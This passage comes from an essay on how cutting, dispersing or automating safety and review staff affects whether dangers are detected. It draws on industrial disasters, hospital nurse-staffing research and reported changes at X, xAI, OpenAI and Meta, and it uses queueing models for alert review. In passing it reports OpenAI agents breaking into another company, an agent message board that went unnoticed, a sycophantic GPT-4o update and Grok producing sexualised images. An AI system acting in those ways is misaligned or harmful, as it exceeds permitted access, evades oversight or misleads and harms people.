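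On the evening of 27 March, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor. The next morning they saw that the crack was about six feet long. Six managers and engineers met and decided to take the reactor out, join the fourth to the sixth with a pipe and restart the plant. Only one of them, the engineer responsible for that area, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had explained the crack or inspected the other reactors. Everyone considered the connecting pipe a routine plumbing job.

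The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. They were also at different heights, so workers welded three lengths into a bent pipe and bolted it between two flexible joints, called bellows. Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind could withstand the pressure. Nobody calculated the forces a bent pipe would put on the bellows, or consulted the maker's guide, which clearly warned against such an arrangement without proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe was ready by the evening of 29 March.

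The court believed that a qualified works engineer with enough authority would have refused to restart until staff had inspected the other reactors and explained the crack. It found that the uninspected reactors did not themselves cause the disaster, but that inspecting them would have kept the plant shut for several days and given staff time to think about the pipe. The court believed they would then have recognised at least some of the problems, but could not be certain. It did conclude that none of the senior staff could even recognise what was "in essence a simple engineering problem".

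Nypro had foreseen the weakness and, when the works engineer left, told the remaining engineers they could call J. F. Hughes, a senior engineer at a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, which owned 45% of Nypro. Hughes told the court that he would have insisted on inspecting the reactors first if anyone had asked him, but nobody at the meeting had seen a problem that called for his advice.

The court did not treat the vacancy as the sole cause. It had no doubt that the wish to resume production led staff to overlook the dangers, though it cleared them of knowingly taking a risk. It found that the area engineer was overworked, and that his concern about the crack and the difficult removal of the reactor distracted him from the pipe. Nobody tested the strength of the assembly before fitting it. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room, which stood close to the reactors, so a different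 site or a stronger building might have saved some of them. The court recommended special care over any decision that the holder of a vacant post would normally have made or advised on.

### Longford, 1998

In the early 1990s, Esso Australia moved its plant engineers from the Longford gas works in Victoria to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away. On 25 September 1998, a heat exchanger at Longford broke open and the escaping gas caught fire. The accident killed two employees, injured eight others and cut off most of the state's gas supply for about two weeks.

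That morning the pumps that circulated hot oil through part of the plant had stopped, and staff could not restart them for hours. The heat exchanger, which normally ran at about 100°C, cooled to about −48°C, and its steel became brittle. When staff got a pump working, the hot oil put sudden stress on the cold metal and cracked it. The people running the plant could have prevented this by shutting off the cold liquid early, but they did not know how dangerous the cold was.

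*Longford*, the Victorian coroner's inquest findings, draws heavily on a royal commission's 1999 report. The commission concluded that moving the engineers "appears to have had a lasting impact on operational practices" at the plant. Operators no longer picked up knowledge from engineers in everyday conversation, and the engineers no longer knew the plant closely. The commission did not think phone calls and site visits could replace this contact. Esso had not assessed the risks of the move beforehand.

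Esso denied that the move mattered, but its two arguments were weak. Its production manager told the commission that a data system gave the engineers in Melbourne current and past readings from the plant. But only about 30% of the instruments in that part of the plant fed the system, and the Melbourne group set up to monitor the plants mostly worked on specific projects. He also said that the plant manager was an engineer, but the plant manager was away that day. When the most senior person on site telephoned the plant manager about a leak, the plant manager told him to ring the production manager in Melbourne, who was out, so the caller left a message.

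The commission thought that regular monitoring by qualified engineers would very probably have revealed the warning signs. Operators had run the plant for long periods with alarms on and had come to see them as a nuisance. On 28 August, four weeks before the fire, the flow of hot oil had also stopped and the vessels had cooled, though less severely than on the day of the fire, and nobody had filed a report. Esso's staff rarely reported such upsets unless somebody was hurt or something broke, so the company had no record that could have shown it that staff were missing this kind of danger.

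Even so, the commission did not see the move as the main cause. It blamed the operators' and supervisors' ignorance of the danger directly on inadequate training, and found that the plant had no current procedure for a loss of oil flow. Every year from 1995 to 1998, Esso budgeted for a detailed hazard study of the plant, but it never carried one out. The commission found it inconceivable that such a study would have missed the factors behind the accident. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999) reported that the commission mainly blamed management and singled out training. An engineer on site could have made up for some of these failures, but better training might have prevented the accident without one.

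People elsewhere in the company knew of the danger. Esso's risk engineers had studied at least two scenarios in which extreme cold could make steel brittle, but the results had not reached the operators (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004, *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements*). An out-of-date manual told staff to shut down the affected part of the plant if the oil stopped, but few of them knew the manual existed. A Navy-trained maintenance fitter recognised the danger and left with his colleagues just before the explosion. The production coordinator testified that he, too, had known that a very cold vessel might crack if struck, but this incomplete knowledge did not lead him to stop the hot oil.

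Conlin and O'Meara assessed Longford with a British method for judging whether a plant has enough staff to detect a hazard, diagnose it and recover in time. Longford failed all six of the method's practical principles. One operator had testified to receiving 8,500 alarms in a twelve-hour shift, or about twelve a minute. Conlin and O'Meara worked from the commission's evidence rather than with the plant's own staff, and they acknowledged that the commission had concentrated on what went wrong, which may have made the result look worse.

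### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was surprised to realise, after many hours of testimony, that nobody had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited them to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

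The commission found that cuts to the staff responsible for safety, reliability and quality had seriously limited this work at NASA's headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. At Marshall, the number of these staff fell as the number of flights rose. The commission did not publish the size of the cuts, but it reported that the chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had 20 staff. One spent a quarter of their time on safety, reliability and quality for the shuttle programme and another spent a tenth, together about a third of one full-time post. The commission attributed the cuts to a belief that routine flights would need less checking. It rejected that belief because the shuttle was still new and complicated.

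It also identified an error that adequate safety staff should have caught. Only one of the shuttle's first nine flights showed damage to the O-rings in the main booster joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half did. A likely cause was that NASA had raised the pressure used in a leak test, and the higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. Nobody had put the figures together. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality, told the commission that "the data just jumps off the page" once someone did.

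An engineer from almost any field could have noticed this trend, but somebody had to have the job of looking across all the flights. NASA's panel for examining dangers to shuttle crews had also stopped functioning around the time its chairman retired in 1981. The safety group that replaced it took on neither its members nor its duties, and the commission concluded that this left the shuttle programme with no focal point for flight safety.

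More safety staff alone might not have prevented the Challenger disaster. At Marshall, the safety office reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware it checked, so any extra checkers would have worked under the same director. In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring the centres to report flight safety problems to the programme's management. Many problem reports wrongly described the main joint as having a reliable backup seal. The commission found that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had come to see the damaged seals as a tolerable risk (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

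Thiokol's engineers had also warned against flying in such cold weather the night before the launch, but their managers overruled them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that even the engineers who knew the joint best had gradually come to regard some damage as normal. An independent safety office might have challenged that view. The commission judged only that the accident "might have been avoided" if the safety programme had worked properly. NASA afterwards created an office for safety, reliability and quality whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator.

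These inquiries worked back from disasters to their causes, and knowing the outcome made the missing expert easy to see. Nobody has counted the chemical works that went months without a works engineer and had no accident. To find out how much staffing matters in general, researchers need reliable counts of harm from many similar workplaces with different numbers of staff.

### Nurses, patients and deaths

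The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where ward nurses watch for signs that patients are getting worse and deaths are recorded. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Linda Aiken, Sean Clarke and colleagues surveyed 10,184 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals about their workloads and linked the answers to the records of 232,342 surgical patients from 1998 and 1999. After adjusting for patients' condition and for the hospitals' size, technology and teaching status, they found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days of admission.

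The effect compounds, so the odds of death were about 31% higher in a hospital with eight patients per nurse than in one with four. Aiken and colleagues estimated that this difference meant about five extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

They also measured "failure to rescue", the death of a patient who has developed a complication. Each extra patient per nurse raised the odds of this by 7% too. This measure is more directly relevant to error detection, because many patients with complications survive if somebody notices in time.

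A 2003 follow-up study of the same hospitals found that, after adjusting for staffing, the odds of death were 5% lower for every ten percentage points more nurses with a bachelor's degree. In *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (2014), Aiken and other colleagues examined both staffing and education, using data on 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over in 300 hospitals and a survey of 26,516 nurses. One more patient per nurse was again associated with about 7% higher odds of death, while ten percentage points more nurses with degrees were associated with about 7% lower odds. By these estimates, patients would be almost 30% less likely to die in a hospital with six patients per nurse and 60% of nurses holding degrees than in one with eight patients per nurse and 30% holding degrees.

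In a keynote published by the European Academy of Nursing Science (2016), Walter Sermeus interpreted the two effects as different kinds of failure. Nurses with less education may not recognise an early warning sign, and overloaded nurses may skip checks they know are necessary. A quarter of the nurses in the wider European project said they did not have time to watch their patients properly.

All of these studies are observational, so they cannot show that staffing caused the difference. A hospital that can afford more nurses may also have better surgeons and equipment, and a well-run hospital may find it easier to recruit graduates. Haegdorens, Van Bogaert and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*, criticised earlier research for using whole-hospital figures or adjusting poorly for such differences. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues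 (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warned that studies that look only at nurses may attribute to nurses effects that are partly due to doctors or other staff. Research on several professions together is not much stronger in design. Of the 12 studies in the review *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, ten were cross-sectional, meaning they compared hospitals at one time and did not follow them as staffing changed.

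Comparing the same ward on different days avoids some of these problems, because the building, the management and most of the equipment stay the same. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) did this with rosters from three hospitals in one NHS trust. An extra twelve-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with 9.6% lower odds of a patient dying, though the margin of error was wide enough that the true benefit could be close to zero. The effect appeared for the hospitals' own registered nurses but not for agency staff or support workers, and a senior nurse made more than twice as much difference as a junior one. This suggests that experience and knowledge of the ward matter as well as the number of staff. However, hospitals may also call in agency nurses on their worst days, which would make those nurses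 look less effective than they are.

### Results from minimum-staffing laws

Laws that force hospitals to employ more nurses provide a stronger test, because hospitals then add staff whether or not they are rich or well run. California set the first statewide limits in 2004, and since 2005 a nurse on an ordinary medical or surgical ward there may care for no more than five patients. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) compared hospitals that already met the standard with those that had to hire. The law reduced patients per nurse in the hospitals that had to hire, but patient safety there did not measurably improve as a result.

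In *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* (2013), Barbara Mark, David Harless and colleagues compared Californian hospitals with those in other states. Failure to rescue fell more in some Californian hospitals than elsewhere, but recorded infections from medical care rose more in some. Infections may really have increased, or better-staffed wards may have noticed and recorded more of them.

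There is clearer evidence of a benefit from a later law in Queensland, Australia. From July 2016 the state required 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse on many wards by day and seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation*, by Matthew McHugh, Linda Aiken and colleagues (2021), compared these hospitals with 28 others in the state before and after the change. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals that had to comply and did not change significantly in the others. One fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, close to the estimates from Pennsylvania and Europe. The government did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, and the study does not independently confirm Aiken's earlier work because she was an author of both. Still, a causal effect is more likely because the hospitals did not choose the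 staffing change that preceded the improvement.

Both laws limited how many patients a nurse could have, but neither required more nurses with degrees. California allows licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, to make up as much as half of the required number. The laws therefore tested the effect of adding nurses, but not of replacing the most knowledgeable ones with the same number of others.

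## Safety posts cut or dispersed at technology and AI companies

A company reported to have dismantled a safety team may have cut the posts and lost the staff's knowledge. It may instead have moved the staff to other teams, which keeps their knowledge but may leave nobody to combine it. Or it may have replaced human reviewers with software, which applies rules written earlier and can miss cases their authors did not foresee. A company that spreads its biologists among research teams can still recognise a dangerous answer about pathogens, but one that dismisses them probably cannot.

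The hospital studies could link staffing to harm because hospitals record every death. Technology companies keep no comparable record of the dangers their staff overlooked, so the evidence about these companies consists mostly of headcounts, response times and accounts from former employees.

### Cutting posts at X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, cut most of its staff and renamed it X the following July. The best figures on its safety staff come from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can order online services to explain how they protect users. In June 2023 the Commissioner sent the company a legal notice with questions about online hate. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (January 2024) compares safety staffing on the day before the takeover with staffing on 31 May 2023.

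| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

In the industry, "trust and safety" means work against abuse, fraud and illegal content. Twitter kept most of the people who read individual posts but lost most of the engineers who build the tools that find posts for review. Moderators can judge only what a user reports or a filter picks out, so losing engineers could let abuse go unseen even if every moderator worked as well as before. Before the takeover, Twitter already had nobody who worked only on hateful conduct, which a broader team covered along with other kinds of abuse.

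The median time to respond to a user's report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for public posts, and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay for direct messages was more serious because the company had no automated tool to detect hate in them and relied entirely on user reports. But staff may also have had more reports to answer. The Commissioner's figures for Australia show about 865,000 reports in the nine months before the takeover and 830,000 in the seven months after it, a rise of 23% from roughly 3,100 a day to 3,800. Fewer staff and more reports would both slow the replies, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

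The company judged that 0.86% of reports before the takeover, and 0.75% of those after it, described a real breach of its rules. eSafety saw no significant difference in how staff treated reports. These percentages are the closest measure of error detection in the data, but a poor one, because a lower percentage could mean that staff missed more breaches, that users sent in more unfounded reports or that the company had become more lenient. To tell these apart, an outsider would have had to judge a sample of reports from both periods by the same standard.

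The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, found that the average weekly number of antisemitic posts in English on the platform rose from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 after it. However, the company made other changes in those months. It reinstated banned accounts and gave them no extra scrutiny. The Commissioner took 6,103 of these accounts to be Australian, of which 194 had been suspended for hateful conduct. The company also disbanded its council of outside safety advisers and began making some offensive posts harder to see without removing them, claiming that these posts reached 81% fewer people. The increase in antisemitic posts therefore cannot show how many more of them the remaining staff missed, or whether a full team would have done better under the new rules.

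The staffing figures also come from the company itself. The Commissioner found that the company's answers did not comply with the notice, although the company later supplied some of the missing information.

Information since 2023 is patchier. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to report its moderation staffing regularly. One report listed 1,849 moderators, which Social Media Today calculated as one for every 297,458 users. In May 2024 the European Commission asked X to explain why its moderation team had shrunk by almost 20% since the previous report and why it covered only seven EU languages, down from 11. X then added 211 moderators in six months, according to TechStory, but its report for the first half of 2025 showed another reduction, Social Media Today found. These figures are not directly comparable with the Commissioner's, which X compiled for a different regulator under different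 definitions.

Trust and safety engineers fared worse. The Information's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* reported in 2025 that X had laid off half of a trust and safety engineering team that had already shrunk from more than 100 people before the takeover to fewer than 20. This team was evidently narrower than the group of 279 engineers in the Australian figures. Musk wanted Grok, a chatbot and the AI model behind it, to take over as many of X's engineering systems as possible, so X was cutting posts while replacing people with software.

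### xAI's annotators and its small safety team

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok and bought X in March 2025. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed at least 500 of its roughly 1,500 annotators, who label and grade Grok's training material. The company said it was scaling back general annotators and would increase the number of specialists tenfold. Shortly before the cuts, it had tested annotators in particular subjects.

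Replacing generalist annotators with specialists could have improved error detection, since one specialist may catch errors that any number of generalists overlook. Whether it did depends on how many specialists xAI hired, in which subjects, and whether any of them worked on safety. Much of an annotator's work makes the model more useful and does little to prevent harm, so the 500 dismissals cannot be counted as 500 lost safety posts.

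The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had worked on safety at xAI had recently announced they were leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February. Within a few weeks the company had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers.

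Musk said some of the departures from xAI were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. But one former employee claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI and alleges that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)).

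Grok later generated more than a million sexualised images, including some that manipulated pictures of minors, according to the OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), a record in an incident database that software compiles from press reports. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

If the former employees are right, the images resulted mainly from a decision to loosen the restrictions. A safety team of two or three could hardly have tested an image generator thoroughly, but even a larger team might have warned against the decision and been overruled. Nobody has published figures on how many dangerous outputs xAI's staff caught before and after the departures. The company also seems never to have had a large safety team, so there is no well-staffed period to compare with 2025.

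### Spreading the Preparedness team's work at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety leadership changed during the weeks of the Hugging Face attack. On 11 July 2026, the day its agents began breaking in, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety. Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, also left around that time, according to a *Financial Times* account summarised in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

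In August the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The company gave responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. Dent (2026) described this as part of a restructuring in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Nobody appears to have lost their job as a result. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead the team, stayed to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

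An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) added this denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, which The Next Web had published without asking OpenAI for comment. The Next Web admitted that this was a mistake. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

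Both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate dangers, but they differ on whether those people and their staff still form a team. To settle this, outsiders would need to know who belongs to any such team, who directs the staff's daily work and who combines their findings before the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model. It is also unclear how Jain's post relates to the executive in Chen's report, because the spokesperson did not say whether she also manages research.

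OpenAI's warning about Astra came about a week after the reported break-up, so the work had not stopped. Whoever evaluated Astra's hacking ability could evidently still recognise a danger and get the company to act on it. But the gain in hacking ability was marked, and OpenAI was paying close attention to the subject just after its own agents had attacked another company. The warning is weak evidence about whether staff would notice a less obvious biological danger, or one that fell between two subjects.

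### The case for placing specialists in other teams

There are good reasons to put safety specialists in product and research teams. They hear about a plan while it is still easy to change, and they know how the team built the system they are checking. For example, if the team that trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update had included a specialist in emotional reliance, that person might have questioned the new reward signal weeks before the tests. A central safety team can become as remote from the models it assesses as Esso's engineers were from the Longford plant.

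An embedded specialist may find it harder to object, however, if the same manager sets both the specialist's priorities and the team's deadline. NASA's safety staff at Marshall had this problem. OpenAI's arrangement may avoid it if the subject leaders answer to a head of safety who is independent of the research schedule. An executive in charge of both research and safety has to weigh warnings against deadlines, but also has the power to stop the research, which may be an advantage over having a separate safety department.

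When a company disperses its safety staff, nobody may be responsible for putting their findings together. As an invented example, suppose two signs look harmless separately but together reveal a danger, and each reaches one of three subject teams at random. The same team receives both signs a third of the time. If the teams pass on only one in five of the signs they consider harmless, someone will have both in about 57% of cases. A single team that collected everything would always have both, although its members would still have to see the connection. NASA had a similar problem with the space shuttle, because nobody had the job of looking at O-ring damage across all the flights.

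A central safety team does not guarantee that warnings reach the right people. OpenAI still had its Preparedness team in May and June 2026, when word of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents. Making somebody responsible for collecting weak warnings from everyone could help whether safety staff are centralised or dispersed.

When a company disperses a safety team, its members can also leave later and take their knowledge with them. OpenAI had earlier dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, which worked on long-term risks or on the company's mission. Achiam led Mission Alignment until early 2026, became chief futurist when OpenAI dissolved it, and had left by August. His departure may have been unrelated to the reorganisation. Still, a count of staff on the day a company splits up a team will miss anyone who leaves afterwards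 because their new work is less interesting or less influential.

Nobody has published OpenAI's error detection rates from before and after July 2026, and a comparison would be hard to interpret because other things changed in the same few months. OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, moved engineers to security, changed its head of safety and began rewriting its framework. The October dismissals of three safety researchers may also have affected what staff were willing to report. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the reorganisation weakened OpenAI's assessments.

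### Replacing human risk reviews at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used to have employees review almost every new feature for whether it could violate privacy, harm minors or spread harmful content. An update could not reach users until the reviewers approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports, based on internal documents obtained by NPR, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

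Under the new process, the team building a feature fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team confirms that it has met the requirements before launching the feature. A person still reviews some projects, including those that involve new risks or whose teams ask for advice, but this is no longer the default. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods.

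Meta wanted to speed up decisions. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decision-making. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, used human expertise for new and complex issues, and audited automated decisions on projects that no person reviewed.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected that NPR had mischaracterised the plan. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview reported in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them so that employees do not have to remember each one. Anything the automated review flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person.

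Sherman's account addresses the fear that a chatbot is making its own decisions about children's safety, but it does not fully address the question of expertise. If the automated review relies on the product team's questionnaire answers, an engineer who does not realise that a new feature lets strangers contact children may give honest answers that trigger no rule. A specialist who examined the feature itself might quickly spot the problem. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

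Krieger also saw room to streamline the reviews. One advantage of automation is that software applies a written rule the same way to every project, at any time of day. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said that companies wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, but with human checks. If software handled 90% of cases and Meta kept all its reviewers, they could spend ten times as long on each remaining case.

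In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was cutting more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Protti told staff that Meta had made enough progress with its technical controls to need fewer people in some areas. Meta therefore used some of the time saved by automation to reduce costs, and how much more time each reviewer has per case depends on how many reviewers remain.

Meta's audits could measure whether automation has made error detection worse. If one in every 100 automatic approvals contained a serious problem, a random audit of 100 approvals would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and an audit of 300 would have a 95% chance. If the auditors recognised only 70% of the problems they reviewed, their chances of finding at least one would fall to 50% and 88%. The auditors therefore need at least as much expertise as the reviewers whose work the software has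 taken over. A fair comparison would also require human reviewers to assess a sample of the same projects without seeing the software's decisions. Allyn and Bond report no audit results and no earlier error rate for the human reviewers.

Other changes at Meta would complicate a comparison of harm before and after. The company had recently ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech, so any of these changes could have caused an increase in harmful posts in 2025. Europe might provide a better comparison. According to the internal documents, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union. If Meta launched the same feature in the United States and Europe but kept more human review in Europe, researchers could compare the problems that later came to light. They would need to know how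 much automation the Irish office used, and to allow for stricter European law and for features that Meta launched later or changed for European users.

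## How much one reviewer can judge, and in which subjects

A reviewer who knows a subject well can still miss a danger when too many cases arrive, because some cases wait too long and others get a hurried look or none at all. When Meta automated most of its risk reviews, it could have given its remaining reviewers more time for each difficult case, but it also cut jobs.

### How a queue grows

Suppose one person answers safety alerts and clears an average of four an hour. If an average of two alerts arrive each hour, they take up 50% of the reviewer's working time. An alert waits 15 minutes on average before the reviewer opens it, and 18% of alerts wait more than half an hour. If an average of 3.6 alerts arrive each hour, they take up 90% of the reviewer's time, the mean wait is 2.25 hours, and 74% of alerts wait more than half an hour. An 80% increase in alerts therefore makes the mean wait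 nine times as long.

These figures come from the simplest standard model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Let λ be the number of alerts that arrive per hour, μ the number the reviewer can clear per hour, and ρ the utilisation, which is λ / μ. Then:

mean wait in hours = ρ / (μ − λ)

share waiting longer than t hours = ρ × e^(−(μ − λ) × t)

The wait depends mainly on spare capacity, μ − λ, which falls from two alerts an hour to 0.4 in the example. A reviewer cannot use a quiet hour to work on alerts that have not yet arrived, so even someone with a little spare time on average falls behind whenever several alerts arrive close together, and needs a long time to catch up.

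| Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15 minutes | 18% |
| 3 | 75% | 45 minutes | 45% |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 74% |
| 3.8 | 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes | 86% |

The model assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently of one another, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that handling times vary a great deal, with many short cases and a few long ones. Real alerts often come in bursts, because one fault can set off several, and this makes the waits longer. The figures above also assume that v, the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean, is 1. For other values of v, the mean wait is the figure above multiplied by (1 + v²) / 2. At 90% utilisation, the wait would be about 1 hour 8 minutes if every alert took exactly 15 minutes, and more than five and a half hours if v were 2.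 Finally, the figures describe a queue that has run for a long time. At 90% utilisation the backlog takes several days to reach its average, so alerts will wait less if the reviewer starts every shift with an empty queue.

Reviewers can shorten the wait for urgent cases by taking them out of order. If one alert in ten is severe and the reviewer always takes severe alerts next, severe alerts wait about 15 minutes on average even at 90% utilisation, while the others wait about two and a half hours. But a person or software first has to recognise which alerts are severe. If staff rated a port sweep as routine, as they might have done at OpenAI in June 2026, it would wait with the other routine alerts and easily exceed the 30-minute limit the company later set.

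Adding a second reviewer cuts the mean wait by far more than half. If two people share the 3.6 alerts an hour and either can judge any of them, the mean wait falls from 2.25 hours to about four minutes, and only 3% of alerts wait more than half an hour. If one knows only network security and the other only biology, and each receives half the alerts, the mean wait is about 12 minutes and 15% wait more than half an hour, because one specialist may be idle while the other has a backlog. A company that wants quick, expert answers therefore needs more staff than if every reviewer knew every subject.

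The easiest way to clear a backlog is to work faster. If the lone reviewer doubled their speed to eight alerts an hour, with 3.6 arriving each hour, the mean wait would fall from 2.25 hours to six minutes. A manager who looked only at waiting times would consider this an excellent result.

### Reading at twice the speed

In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists each read 12 scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and 12 at twice that pace. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (nearly 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster pace.

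This was a pilot study with few readers and few scans, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. The radiologists also knew they were working unusually fast, which may have disturbed them more than a habit of quick reading would. But the experiment compared the same people at two speeds, so the difference cannot come from better radiologists choosing to read more slowly.

Records of everyday work show a weaker effect. *Computed tomographic colonography* examined 4,862 bowel scans for which reading time could be estimated. Radiologists who spent longer on the scans they judged normal found more polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer, but each 16% increase in time went with only a 1% increase in the detection rate. These radiologists chose their own pace and averaged about half an hour on a normal scan. A small change around a comfortable speed may therefore have little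 effect on what reviewers miss, but a backlog that forces them to work twice as fast may make them miss much more.

Nobody has run the same experiment on staff who judge AI alerts. Some alerts need only a glance, so reviewing them faster does no harm. Rushing is riskiest for unusual alerts whose first explanation is harmless but wrong, because the reviewer needs time to look for another.

### Rare dangers

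Reviewers also miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background, much as an airport screener looks for a knife in a bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who seldom found one stopped searching sooner.

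The 1% condition is closest to the work of screeners. In North America, doctors find three or four cancers for every 1,000 women they screen, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Experts also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when the same set was read in a session in which half the cases had cancer.

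Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may decide too quickly that nothing is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that wandering attention explained most of the misses. If they are right, shorter shifts and more varied work could help, but if people mainly decide too quickly, rested reviewers would make the same mistake.

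*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and other colleagues tried seven remedies in a later series of experiments, including pairs of searchers and enforced slowness. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It gave them short bursts of work in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms.

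An AI company could do something similar by mixing realistic planted alerts into a reviewer's queue and revealing the answers promptly, which would give reviewers feedback that their real work seldom provides. The planted alerts would take up time, though, and the extra false alarms would interrupt research or send more innocent users' conversations for further review. Reading a transcript differs from searching a picture, so the size of the effect in AI work is unknown. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed valid warnings while handling many flags, which fits the pattern but could have other causes.

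### Google's contracted raters

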